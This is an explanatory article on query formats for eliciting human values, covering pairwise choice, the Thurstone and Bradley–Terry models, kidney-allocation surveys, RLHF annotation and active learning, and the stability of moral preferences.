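# Pairwise Choice, Rating, Ranking, Bidding and Asking for Reasons as Ways to Learn Human Values

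## Learning a person's values by asking questions

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn their preferences or values. Economists, psychologists and health planners have long used it. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have adopted it because a system that acts for people needs some record of what they care about, and most of that record comes from answers to questions. A survey can ask a person to choose between two options, rate one option, rank several, report how strong a preference is, bid for an option or spend a budget on it, or give reasons. Each kind of question, together with the answers it allows, is called a query format.

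In many areas, researchers can check answers against outside evidence, such as whether people who said they would buy a phone later bought it. Moral questions offer no such check. If two question formats give different results about which of two patients should receive a kidney, no outside fact shows which result to keep.

### From an answer to a decision

An answer covers only the case in the question, but a machine will have to decide other cases too. To generalize from the answers, researchers use a response model, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each possible answer. These probabilities usually depend on latent utilities, which are unobserved numbers that represent how good the person thinks each option is. A statistical program searches for the utilities that would make the recorded answers most likely, and a second program uses them to decide new cases.

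*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses people's moral judgments to help decide who receives a kidney. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and an algorithm chooses the swaps. Often several solutions yield the same number of transplants, and the team wanted moral judgments to break the tie. They asked 100 online workers which facts about a patient should count. From the most frequent answers they took three attributes with two values each: age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (rare or frequent) and general health (no other major problem, or a skin cancer in remission). These combine into eight patient profiles, which form 28 possible pairs.

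Another 289 people then chose between the two patients in every pair. The team scored each profile by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the gap between their utilities. Their matching algorithm first maximized the number of transplants and used the scores only to break ties. In simulations, patients with the highest-scoring profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest-scoring profile. Without the scores, about 62% of patients with each profile found a match. Freedman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and did not recommend their scores to any hospital.

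Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public while they chose between patients. One participant gave each patient points for favourable features and added them up, which is roughly what a utility model assumes. Another looked at years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close. A weighted sum of features describes this threshold rule badly. When shown a list of strategies, most participants said that weighing the features fitted them well, but they could say only which features weighed more, never by exactly how much. A method that learns values from people's answers may therefore have to infer rules for some people and utilities for others.

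### Two patients and one kidney

One example will make the formats easier to compare. Patients A and B both need the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from it, has one dependant and has waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants and has waited 3 years. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gave survey participants a comparison with these figures and two other features, obesity and working hours after the transplant, which are left out here. It is a hard case, with about 53% of the answers favouring A. For questions that need a third option, patient C would gain 5 years, has no dependants and has waited 7 years.

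| Query format | The question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of A and B should get the kidney? | B |
| Rating | From 0 to 100, how strong is A's claim to the kidney? (Then the same for B.) | A: 70, B: 75 |
| Ranking | In what order should A, B and C have a claim to it? | B, A, C |
| Strength report | Which of A and B should get it, and how much stronger is that claim, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely)? | B, 3 |
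| Bid | You have 100 points for ten decisions like this. How many will you spend to have your choice prevail here? | 15, for B |
| Request for reasons | Which of A and B should get it, and why? | B, because ten extra years matter more than one dependant |

The same person could give all six answers, and all six favour B, but they differ in what else a researcher can do with them. The pairwise answer shows only that the person chose B. If the survey allows no "equal" or "undecided", this is a forced choice, and the person may have picked B even though the two claims seemed equal. The ratings place each patient on a scale, though one person's 70 may be another's 50. The ranking shows the person's preferences for three pairs at once. The bid uses up 15 points, which the person no longer has when the next patient comes up. The reason names no particular patient and could guide a decision about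 people the survey never described, provided that somebody can turn it into something a program can apply.

### Order and strength

Ordinal information shows which option is better. Cardinal information also shows how much better, so that one difference can be set against another.

A ranking doesn't show how much a person prefers one option to another. The person who ranks B first, A second and C third could have any utilities that decrease in that order. If they are 10 for B, 9 for A and 0 for C, the person thinks A is nearly as good as B and far better than C, but if A's utility is 1, the person thinks A is hardly better than C.

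The difference matters once risk is involved. Suppose the hospital can give the kidney to A now, or send it to another centre where B and C each have an even chance of receiving it. If the person judges risky options by their average utility, sending it away is worth 5 (half of 10 plus half of 0), so someone who puts A at 9 should want A to get the kidney, while someone who puts A at 1 should want it sent away. A researcher who has only the ranking cannot tell these two people apart.

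What cardinal information pins down is the ratio between differences:

$$\frac{u_A - u_C}{u_B - u_C}$$

With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, this ratio is 0.9. Doubling every utility and adding ten gives 30, 28 and 10, and the ratio is still 0.9, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm it is. Squaring the original utilities gives 100, 81 and 0, which keeps the order but lowers the ratio to 0.81, so the relative strengths of the preferences have changed.

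Whether a machine needs to know how strongly people prefer one option to another depends on its job. In Freedman and colleagues' study, the fitted scores fell steeply, from 1 for the top profile to 0.24 for the next and 0.003 for the last. When they reran the simulations with weights in the same order but almost level, from 1 down to 0.993, the matches hardly changed. That makes sense because the scores were used to break ties, which mostly requires knowing which of two patients goes first. The researchers also warned against reading too much into the steep scores. A top score four times the next one means that people very seldom passed over that profile, but it does not show that saving such a patient is four times as important. They likewise refused to use the scores to choose between, say, two patients of one profile and three of another, because they had never asked anyone that question.

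Designing a points system requires knowing how much each attribute matters, as well as how the attributes rank. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which designs the rules for allocating organs in the United States, planned to replace its fixed classes of kidney patients with one composite score. In *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, Larkin (2022) reports that 431 participants, about two thirds of them professionals at transplant hospitals, compared eight attributes in pairs and marked the strength of each preference from 1 to 9. Medical urgency ranked highest and short transport distance lowest. That ranking alone can't determine when a long wait should outweigh medical urgency, because a composite score adds up the points for all attributes and the result depends on the size of each weight. The weights have not yet been used to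 decide such cases, as the project has been on pause since July 2025, according to the minutes of a kidney committee meeting (OPTN, 2025).

### What the answer is supposed to be about

A woman whose brother is patient A may badly want him to get the kidney and still think patient B should have it. Her wish is a preference for her own or her family's benefit, while her view about B is a moral judgment about what should be done, regardless of who is asking. People may report the wish when a survey asks "Which would you like?" and the judgment when it asks "Which should get it?" For this reason, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* receive the kidney, rather than whom they would give it to.

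Small changes in wording can further change what a question measures. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for a person who answers such questions for an AI developer. In the first, the person guesses what the developers would say, which a question about company policy encourages. In the second, the person's answers are evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks, as when the question is whether most people would find a text offensive. In the third, the person has some authority of their own, as a member of a representative group, to settle what the system should do. In the kidney case, these roles correspond to a question about the hospital's rules, a question about public opinion and a vote, and one participant could honestly answer A, B and A. Coyne objects that developers seldom say which role they want. The objection is fair, because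 the choice of role determines who should be asked and what counts as a mistake.

A survey can ask about the considerations that support a judgment instead of the judgment itself. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant for reconnecting with an old friend, it matters that the place is open, but only the wish for intimacy counts as a value. Klingefjord and colleagues favor values over preferences as a target because a preference depends on how the person currently understands the options.

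The kidney interviews show that people can make the same choice for different reasons. Keswani and colleagues presented a pair with the same conflict as the running example, in which patient A would gain ten years of life and had a dependant, while patient B would gain twenty years and had none. Of the 20 participants, 12 chose A. One reasoned that ten more years would be the difference between "leaving a child and leaving a young adult". Another thought the other features cancelled out and decided by time on the waiting list. A dataset would record both answers as "A", but only the first participant would lose their main reason for choosing A if that patient had no dependant.

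People can care about the same feature for different reasons. Some participants cared about waiting time because a long wait suggested urgency, some because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought those who had queued longest should go first. Several of those concerned about suffering counted the wait only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. They would count patient A's five years but not patient B's three, while someone who cares about the queue would count every year for both patients.

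### Information, burden and consistency

Three standards are useful for comparing the formats. One is information, meaning how much an answer narrows down what the person might value. An answer can show the order of the person's preferences, how strong they are, or a consideration that carries over to new cases. How informative it is also depends on what the researcher already knew, so an answer of "B" adds little if everyone picks B.

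Cognitive burden is the time and mental effort that answering takes. Participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues typically needed five to seven seconds for a pair of patients, whereas Keswani and colleagues set aside some 45 minutes for each interview and paid at least $20. Effort is harder to measure than time, so researchers also ask people how difficult a decision felt. One participant in the OPTN exercise wrote "this one is so hard" about choosing between an urgent patient and one who might never find another match.

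Consistency has three parts. Consistency over time, or response stability, is how often a person gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Boerstler and colleagues repeated some of their pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout to make the pairs harder to recognise. They measured the share of showings in which a participant made their more frequent choice. Someone who picks A in eight showings out of ten scores 80%, and with two options nobody can score below 50%. People did sometimes reverse themselves on controversial pairs. Consistency within a set of answers means that the answers fit together. If a person prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, the preferences form a cycle that no set of utilities can reproduce. Consistency between formats means that the same person does not rate A above B and then choose B. Many methods assume this kind of consistency, called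 procedure invariance, in which equivalent query formats reveal the same preferences.

Consistent answers alone are weaker evidence of a person's values than they seem. A participant who always picks the patient with more years to gain, just to finish the survey quickly, will look consistent. A changed answer can also be an improvement. Four of Keswani's 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining themselves, which looks more like thinking than noise. Disagreement between people doesn't count against a format either, because two participants can each be consistent and want different patients to live.

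### How AI developers collect judgments

The largest use of these methods in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Coyne describes it in four steps. First, human annotators compare or rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Second, the developer combines the annotators' judgments, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the combined judgments to train a reward model, a second model that gives any possible output a score. Fourth, the developer trains the language model further so that outputs with higher scores become more likely. The kidney exchange followed the same steps, with a table of eight scores instead of a reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model on the comparisons without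 a separate reward model.

Developers still pay people for this work, though they publish little about it. In the system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (quoted on ConductAtlas, a website that compares such documents). *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Google's reports on its Gemini models confirm the use of preference data to train reward models but do not give the amount of data or describe any filtering. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives more detail about its procedure. Its annotators could consult search engines and other language models while judging a pair of responses. They prioritized pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and the team discarded a pair if the annotator could not decide.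 This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it leaves fewer of the pairs on which people's values are most likely to differ.

Researchers disagree about whether the remaining answers express preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no settled view and make one up on the spot, so developers should test whether an answer reflects a genuine preference before combining it with others. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that what a reward model learns can depend on whose comparisons the developer keeps. It does not prove that the removed answers were meaningless, because those annotators may have held different views as well as less stable ones.

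## Pairwise choice and how answers become scores

In pairwise choice, researchers can measure how far apart two options are because people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. If someone always picks patient A over patient B, the answers show only which patient they prefer. If they pick A three times out of four, their preference for A must be weak enough that something else, such as mood or attention, sometimes reverses it.

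### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, turned this idea into a formula for tasks such as comparing two samples of handwriting. He assumed that each look at a sample gives the judge an impression of its quality, and that these impressions vary in a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a typical value, which is the sample's position on that judge's scale. The judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment, and is not allowed to answer "equal".

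The gap between two such impressions also follows a normal distribution, so the share of occasions on which A wins shows how far apart the typical values are:

$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the positions, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure how much the impressions vary, and $r$ is the correlation between them. $x_{AB}$ is A's share of wins converted to a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that impressions of every option vary equally and independently. If the unit is the standard deviation of those impressions, the formula becomes $S_A - S_B = \sqrt{2}\,x_{AB}$, and a person who picks A 75% of the time puts A about 0.95 units above B.

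Assuming that impressions of every item vary equally can distort the scores. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens in which the best beats the middle one 71% of the time and the middle one beats the worst 71% of the time. The gap between the best and the middle is one and a half times the gap between the middle and the worst, because impressions of the better specimens vary more. In a kidney survey, impressions of a patient could also vary more if the patient's situation is hard to imagine, so equal percentages might not mean equal gaps.

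The law also needs many answers. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone wrote that it applies ideally to a single observer who judges every pair several hundred times. Nobody will judge the same two kidney patients that often, so researchers often use single answers from many people instead. Thurstone thought this safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". People who disagree about whether a patient's dependants should count are split in this way.

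### From odds to the Bradley–Terry model

Researchers now more often use the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Ernst Zermelo proposed it for rating chess players in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley (1982) recalls in *Paired Comparisons* that he came to the subject through taste tests, where people judge more easily when they compare only a few samples at a time.

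*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to justify the formula. One of the simplest starts from odds, meaning how many times a person picks A for each time they pick B. Suppose someone picks A over B 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and picks B over C equally often. If the odds multiply, the odds of A over C are 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, so the person should pick A over C 90% of the time.

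When odds multiply, their logarithms add. A researcher can therefore give C a utility of 0 and set every other patient's utility to the logarithm of the odds of that patient against C. B gets ln 3, or about 1.10, and A gets ln 9, or about 2.20. The log odds for any pair are then the difference between the two utilities, and solving for the probability gives the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = u_A - u_B \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

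Many papers report a score $\pi = e^{u}$ instead of the utility. The probability of choosing A over B is then $\pi_A/(\pi_A+\pi_B)$, and the three patients score 9, 3 and 1.

From the same two choice rates, Thurstone's Case V predicts that people will choose A over C 91% of the time. The two models usually give very similar results on real data too, so a researcher can choose between them mostly on convenience.

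### Fitting the model to one person's answers

Real answers seldom multiply so neatly. Imagine that over several weeks the person sees each of the three pairs 20 times. They pick A over B 15 times and B over C 15 times, as before, but A over C only 16 times instead of 18. No set of utilities reproduces all three figures, so the researcher settles for the set with the highest likelihood (the probability of the whole record),

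$$L(u) = \prod_{i<j} P(i \succ j)^{\,w_{ij}}\; P(j \succ i)^{\,w_{ji}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times the person picked $i$ over $j$. At the maximum, the number of wins that the model predicts for each patient equals the number in the record, which is 31 for A, 20 for B and 9 for C. The best fit puts A 0.86 above B and B 0.86 above C. It predicts choice rates of 70%, 70% and 85%, where the record has 75%, 75% and 80%.

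Bradley describes a way to test whether such a compromise is acceptable by comparing the Bradley–Terry model's fit with that of a looser model that gives every pair its own probability. In a taste test with 372 judgments of four versions of a product, the looser model did not fit significantly better. In his experience, the Bradley–Terry model usually suited food and consumer tests, and where it failed, one or more products often had a characteristic the others lacked. The model might fail in the same way in a kidney survey where only one patient had a criminal record.

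### What the choices leave undetermined

Adding the same number to every utility leaves the differences unchanged, so giving C a utility of 0 is only a convention.

The size of the unit is arbitrary as well. A fuller version of the model divides the utility difference by a number $s$ that represents how noisy the person's answers are:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/s}}$$

Doubling both the utilities and $s$ changes none of the probabilities, so the answers can't separate the two. Someone who picks A 75% of the time gets a gap of 1.10, while someone who picks A 95% of the time gets 2.94. The second person may care more about the difference between the patients, or may only answer more consistently. The scores therefore can't show that one person's preference is stronger than another's. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called his unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out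 that the method still allows checks of internal consistency.

Only the ratios between the gaps in one person's scores are meaningful. In the example with 75% choice rates, A is twice as far above C as B is. Pairwise choices can therefore yield cardinal information, but all of it comes from how often the person reverses a choice and from the assumption that noise is the same for every pair.

If a person picks A every time, no finite estimate of A's utility is best, because raising it always makes the recorded choices more probable. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite estimates: however the options are divided into two groups, the person must have picked something from each group over something in the other at least once. When the choices don't meet this condition, researchers usually pool answers from many people or assume that extreme utilities are unlikely.

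Pooling people's answers changes what the scores mean. A 75% choice rate for A can come from a group in which everybody wavers between A and B, or from one in which three quarters always choose A and the rest always choose B. The model gives both groups the same score gap of 1.10.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that preferences are transitive. Suppose a person picks patient A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time, perhaps because a different feature decides each pair. All three patients win equally often, so the best fit gives them equal utilities and predicts 50% for every pair. The scores make the person look indifferent even though they have a clear preference in each pair.

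The standard model also assumes that one number per option captures everything the person cares about. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) points out that someone choosing between saving 1,000 people and saving their mother may be unable to decide, whereas someone choosing between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag doesn't care. If either person answers at random, the model treats their two options as equally good.

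Flanigan and Si's other objection is about people who want a decision rule to be fair as a whole, for example without placing harm disproportionately on one group. For them, who should win in one case depends on who wins in the others, and a question about a single pair leaves the other cases out. Flanigan and Si show that pairwise answers cannot reveal the strongest concerns of this kind, even to a researcher who suspects they exist.

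The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate answers, which assumes that errors are independent. A person who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it breaks that assumption. Showing that person the same pair twenty times then gives less evidence than twenty independent answers would, so the scores look more certain than they are.

### From known patients to new ones

Scores for A, B and C are no help when patient D arrives. To cover new cases, researchers describe each option by its features and make its utility a weighted sum of them:

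$$u(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$$

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Bradley Terry model* credits this version to A. Springall. The program estimates a weight for each feature instead of a utility for each patient, and the weights apply to anyone whose features are known.

In the running example the features are years of life gained, dependants and years on the waiting list. Patient D would gain 10 years, has two dependants and has only just joined the list. Here are two sets of weights and the utilities that follow from them:

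| | Per year of life | Per dependant | Per year of waiting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting counts little | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Waiting counts a lot | 0.34 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 8.4 |

Both sets of weights put A 1.1 above B and B 1.1 above C, so both fit a person who picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time. But the model predicts that this person will pick D over A 80% of the time if waiting counts little, and 8% of the time if it counts a lot. Three patients are too few to determine three weights, however often the person compares them. A survey meant to generalize needs pairs across which the features vary independently.

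### The kidney exchange study from start to finish

Freedman and colleagues used pairwise answers in simulated kidney transplants. To choose the patient features, they asked each survey participant to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants named age as relevant 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. The team used only these three features because the next most common, dependants, had only 18 mentions. The instructions had given age as an example, which the researchers acknowledge probably raised its count. They also suspect that some attributes, such as a criminal record, scored low because few people thought of them in a medical survey.

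Participants in the main survey judged the 28 pairs in random order and took about seven minutes on average. Half saw the two patients in reversed positions on the screen, to guard against a habit of picking the upper one. The team pooled the 8,092 choices and fitted the Bradley–Terry model twice, first with a separate score for each profile and then with scores built from the three features.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer in remission | Share of comparisons won | Separate score | Feature-based score |
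|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 94.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | rare | yes | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | frequent | no | 63.3% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | rare | no | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | frequent | yes | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70 | rare | yes | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | frequent | no | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | frequent | yes | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

A score of 0.236 against 1 means the model predicts that the patient without cancer will win 81% of the choices between the two. In the feature-based version, cancer multiplies a patient's score by 0.291, frequent drinking by 0.132 and being 70 by 0.089. A patient with more than one of these features gets the product of their multipliers. (The published table appears to list the feature-based scores against the wrong profiles, so they are reordered here to match these products.) These three numbers come close to reproducing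 the separate scores. This is weaker evidence than a test on new patients, since the survey included all eight profiles, and it doesn't establish how to score a patient aged 50.

The matching program broke ties by choosing the solution with the highest total score. The team simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. They had half of the proposed transplants fall through because many real matches fail at the last minute.

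The scores changed outcomes almost only for the pairs that are hardest to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other patients found a match at roughly the same high rate whatever their score. So a history of heavy drinking would lower the chance of a match far more for a patient with type O than for one with an easily matched blood type. Participants could not judge this effect, because the survey showed them only two patients and one kidney.

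Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, later criticized the use of a single set of scores because the program then always ranks a 30-year-old light drinker above an otherwise identical heavy drinker, although some participants chose the heavy drinker. She refitted the same answers with feature weights that vary from person to person. Whenever a patient and donor joined the simulated pool, the program drew a new set of weights and used it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. In the median run, recipients' average rank among the eight profiles was 3.24, where 1 is best, compared with 3.66 under the single set of scores and 4.06 without any priorities. This measure is biased towards the new method because it uses the same random draws to evaluate each match that the program used to choose it. The method also makes a patient's chances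 depend partly on which weights the program draws.

### Picking the most informative pair

With eight profiles, a survey can ask about every pair, but six features with five values each would make 15,625 profiles and more than 122 million pairs. Active learning deals with this by using a program to choose each question based on the earlier answers.

The two sets of weights for patients A to D show how. Asking about A and B again would not help to decide between them, because both predict that A will win 75% of the time. Asking about D and A would help a lot, because one set predicts 80% for D and the other 8%. A common rule scores a question by its expected information gain:

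$$\text{gain} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

$H$ measures uncertainty about the answer in bits, from 0 for a certainty to 1 for an even chance. If the two sets of weights are equally plausible, the gain is 0.99 − 0.55 = 0.44 bits for D against A and zero for A against B. It is also zero for a pair that both sets treat as a tie, because the answer, though hard to predict, doesn't help distinguish the two sets.

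A simpler rule is to ask about the pair that the current best model puts closest to a tie, but this can waste questions. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls information gain the standard rule. It cites earlier work in which choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning and easier questions than trying to rule out as many candidate weights as possible.

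The researcher must also decide what to learn from the questions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) aims to predict the winner of every pair, which doesn't require exact weights. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) is designed for clinicians who have time for only a fixed number of comparisons. Its program picks the questions that reveal most about a treatment's effects in the patients who might receive it, so clinicians don't spend time on weights that hardly affect the decision.

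### When active learning beats random questions

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested two active methods, the information-gain rule and the closest-to-a-tie rule, against random pairs. They simulated 50 respondents for each setting, with 3 to 15 features and 5 to 50 questions. For each question, the active methods drew 1,000 candidate pairs and picked the one their rule ranked first. The team then checked how well the learned weights predicted a respondent's choices in 1,000 other pairs. When respondents had fixed weights and made no errors, both active methods beat random questions in every setting.

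Next, the team changed the respondents' weights partway through. Some respondents began to consider only one feature, as a tired person might, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the information-gain method usually recovered, and it overtook random questions within about 20 more questions even after a complete switch. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods, which had chosen their questions to suit preferences the respondent no longer held, often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse.

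A wrong model class caused similar trouble. Some simulated respondents followed if–then rules, much like the people in the kidney interviews who counted waiting time only above a threshold, but the program still fitted weighted sums. Active learning then did about as well as random questions or worse when there were few features, and only marginally better when there were many. Its advantage also shrank when respondents relied on features that were not available to the program. The advantage remained when only a few pairs of features interacted, as when dependants count for more if the patient is young.

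When respondents had stable weights but sometimes made mistakes comparing the totals, the information-gain method outperformed random questions even at high noise levels. When their weights shifted slightly from one question to the next, active learning lost its advantage at almost every noise level. A researcher who sees only a reversed answer can't easily tell which kind of noise caused it.

These simulations use simple artificial respondents, and a real person might have shifting weights and follow if–then rules at the same time. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers, or letting the program consider both rules and weighted sums, but they note that most of these fixes require knowing the problem in advance. Asking about some random pairs alongside the chosen ones would be a sensible precaution, because the model could then be checked against answers to pairs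 that its earlier guesses didn't select.

Allowing more kinds of answer may also help. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, active learning needed considerably fewer questions when respondents could say they were undecided, probably because that answer shows that a pair lies near the point where the preference flips. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) keeps the usual two answers but constructs pairs that are informative yet still clear enough for a confident choice. It was tested on synthetic data, text summaries and robot tuning, which are unlikely to involve hard moral conflicts.

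For language models, actively selecting pairs may help little. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, using either random or actively selected pairs of responses. Active selection did not consistently improve how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. AI judges supplied the preferences, so the result is weak evidence about projects in which human answers are the main expense. The team also tested only one selection rule, which favoured pairs with a large predicted gap between the responses, nearly the opposite of looking for close calls. A rule based on information gain might have done better.

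## Pairwise choice in moral cases

The Bradley–Terry model treats changed answers as random error around one fixed preference. This assumption is plausible in a taste test. In a moral case, a person who picks patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday may have made a mistake, but they may also have changed their mind or never had a view.

### The same patients, twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people reverse their choices. They recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. The smaller study described patients by life gained, children, drinking and past crimes. The larger one used life gained, elderly dependants, waiting time, working hours and obesity. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the smaller study and twice in the larger, so anyone who finished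 the larger study saw each of them twenty times. Most of the other pairs were random, but two were attention checks, in which the transplant was described as shortening one patient's life.

Many participants dropped out, and the results rest on the 19 and 52 people who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions.

The team had designed three of the six repeated pairs to be easy. On these, over 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and participants kept to their own usual choice about 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs in the larger study, they kept to it only 86% to 88% of the time. In the smaller study, just one of the pairs meant to be controversial divided people enough to count, and there the figure was 90%. So on these four pairs, participants went against their usual choice in 10% to 14% of showings. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18% and its discussion 10–15%.)

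On the hard pair used in the running example, 15 participants gave the same answer every time, while 4 chose their usual patient less than 60% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

An average of 86% is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin at each of twenty showings would score about 59% on average, since one patient usually comes out ahead by luck. The score also ignores the order of the answers. A participant who picks A ten times and then B ten times seems to have changed their mind, but scores 50%, the same as one who alternates.

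Carelessness probably doesn't explain the reversals. In the larger study, participants were asked to confirm each choice in a window, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers that went against a participant's usual choice also took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds for the running example, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, just like the hard ones.

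Stability depended more on how close the two patients were for the participant. Boerstler and colleagues fitted feature weights to each participant's answers and found that these were less stable when the participant's own weights gave the two patients similar scores (on the hard pairs, the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the fits included the repeated pairs, and anyone who changed their answer on a pair would tend to get weights that made it look close.

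The team also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. The researchers were surprised that the gap was so small. It probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because a session's sixty answers give only a rough model, while the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions and were less rough. Even an artificial respondent who followed one rule perfectly reached only 89% agreement between sessions.

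### Noise, a new view or no view yet

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design in a larger study. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and were included in the results. Patients were now described by eight features. Participants went against their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when more features conflicted. The team avoided the circularity in the earlier result by estimating each person's weights only from pairs that did not repeat, and answers were still less stable when the choice was close.

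Some of the instability was more than noise. Agreement between a person's session models fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). If people had fixed views and made only random errors, the time between sessions would not affect agreement.

The team then divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models:

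| Answers | Model | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They also simplified, but started from more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little; they kept weighing many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many features but changed the weights |

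Dividing people at the median puts some of them in the "unstable" groups no matter how steady everyone is, so these counts are weak evidence of how common unsettled views are.

The table is more useful for showing how hard a change is to interpret. People who came to rely on fewer features may have grown tired, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier answers. Or practice may have taught them what they care about, in which case it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, don't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

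Instability also limits how well a model can predict people's choices. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. But for the unstable group, errors also tended to grow as people answered more questions after the model was trained, which suggests that the model was going out of date.

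Boerstler and colleagues raise a third possibility, that a person who is indifferent between two patients can pick A today and B tomorrow without changing their view. Such a person thinks either patient may have the kidney, but the survey gives them no way to say so. This matters most for close pairs. Answers to those pairs reveal the most about where a person draws the line, and active learning often selects such pairs, but people are also most likely to reverse those answers.

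### What a forced choice hides

The best-known forced choices about a moral question come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors decided which of two groups a driverless car should spare when it couldn't save both. It gathered about 40 million decisions from over 2.3 million people. The accidents in each pair differed on several of nine dimensions, including age, sex, social status, fitness and number of lives, and the researchers estimated statistically how much each dimension affected people's choices. Visitors strongly preferred to save the young and to save more lives. They also preferred to save people of high status and, weakly, women. They could not answer that a dimension should make no difference.

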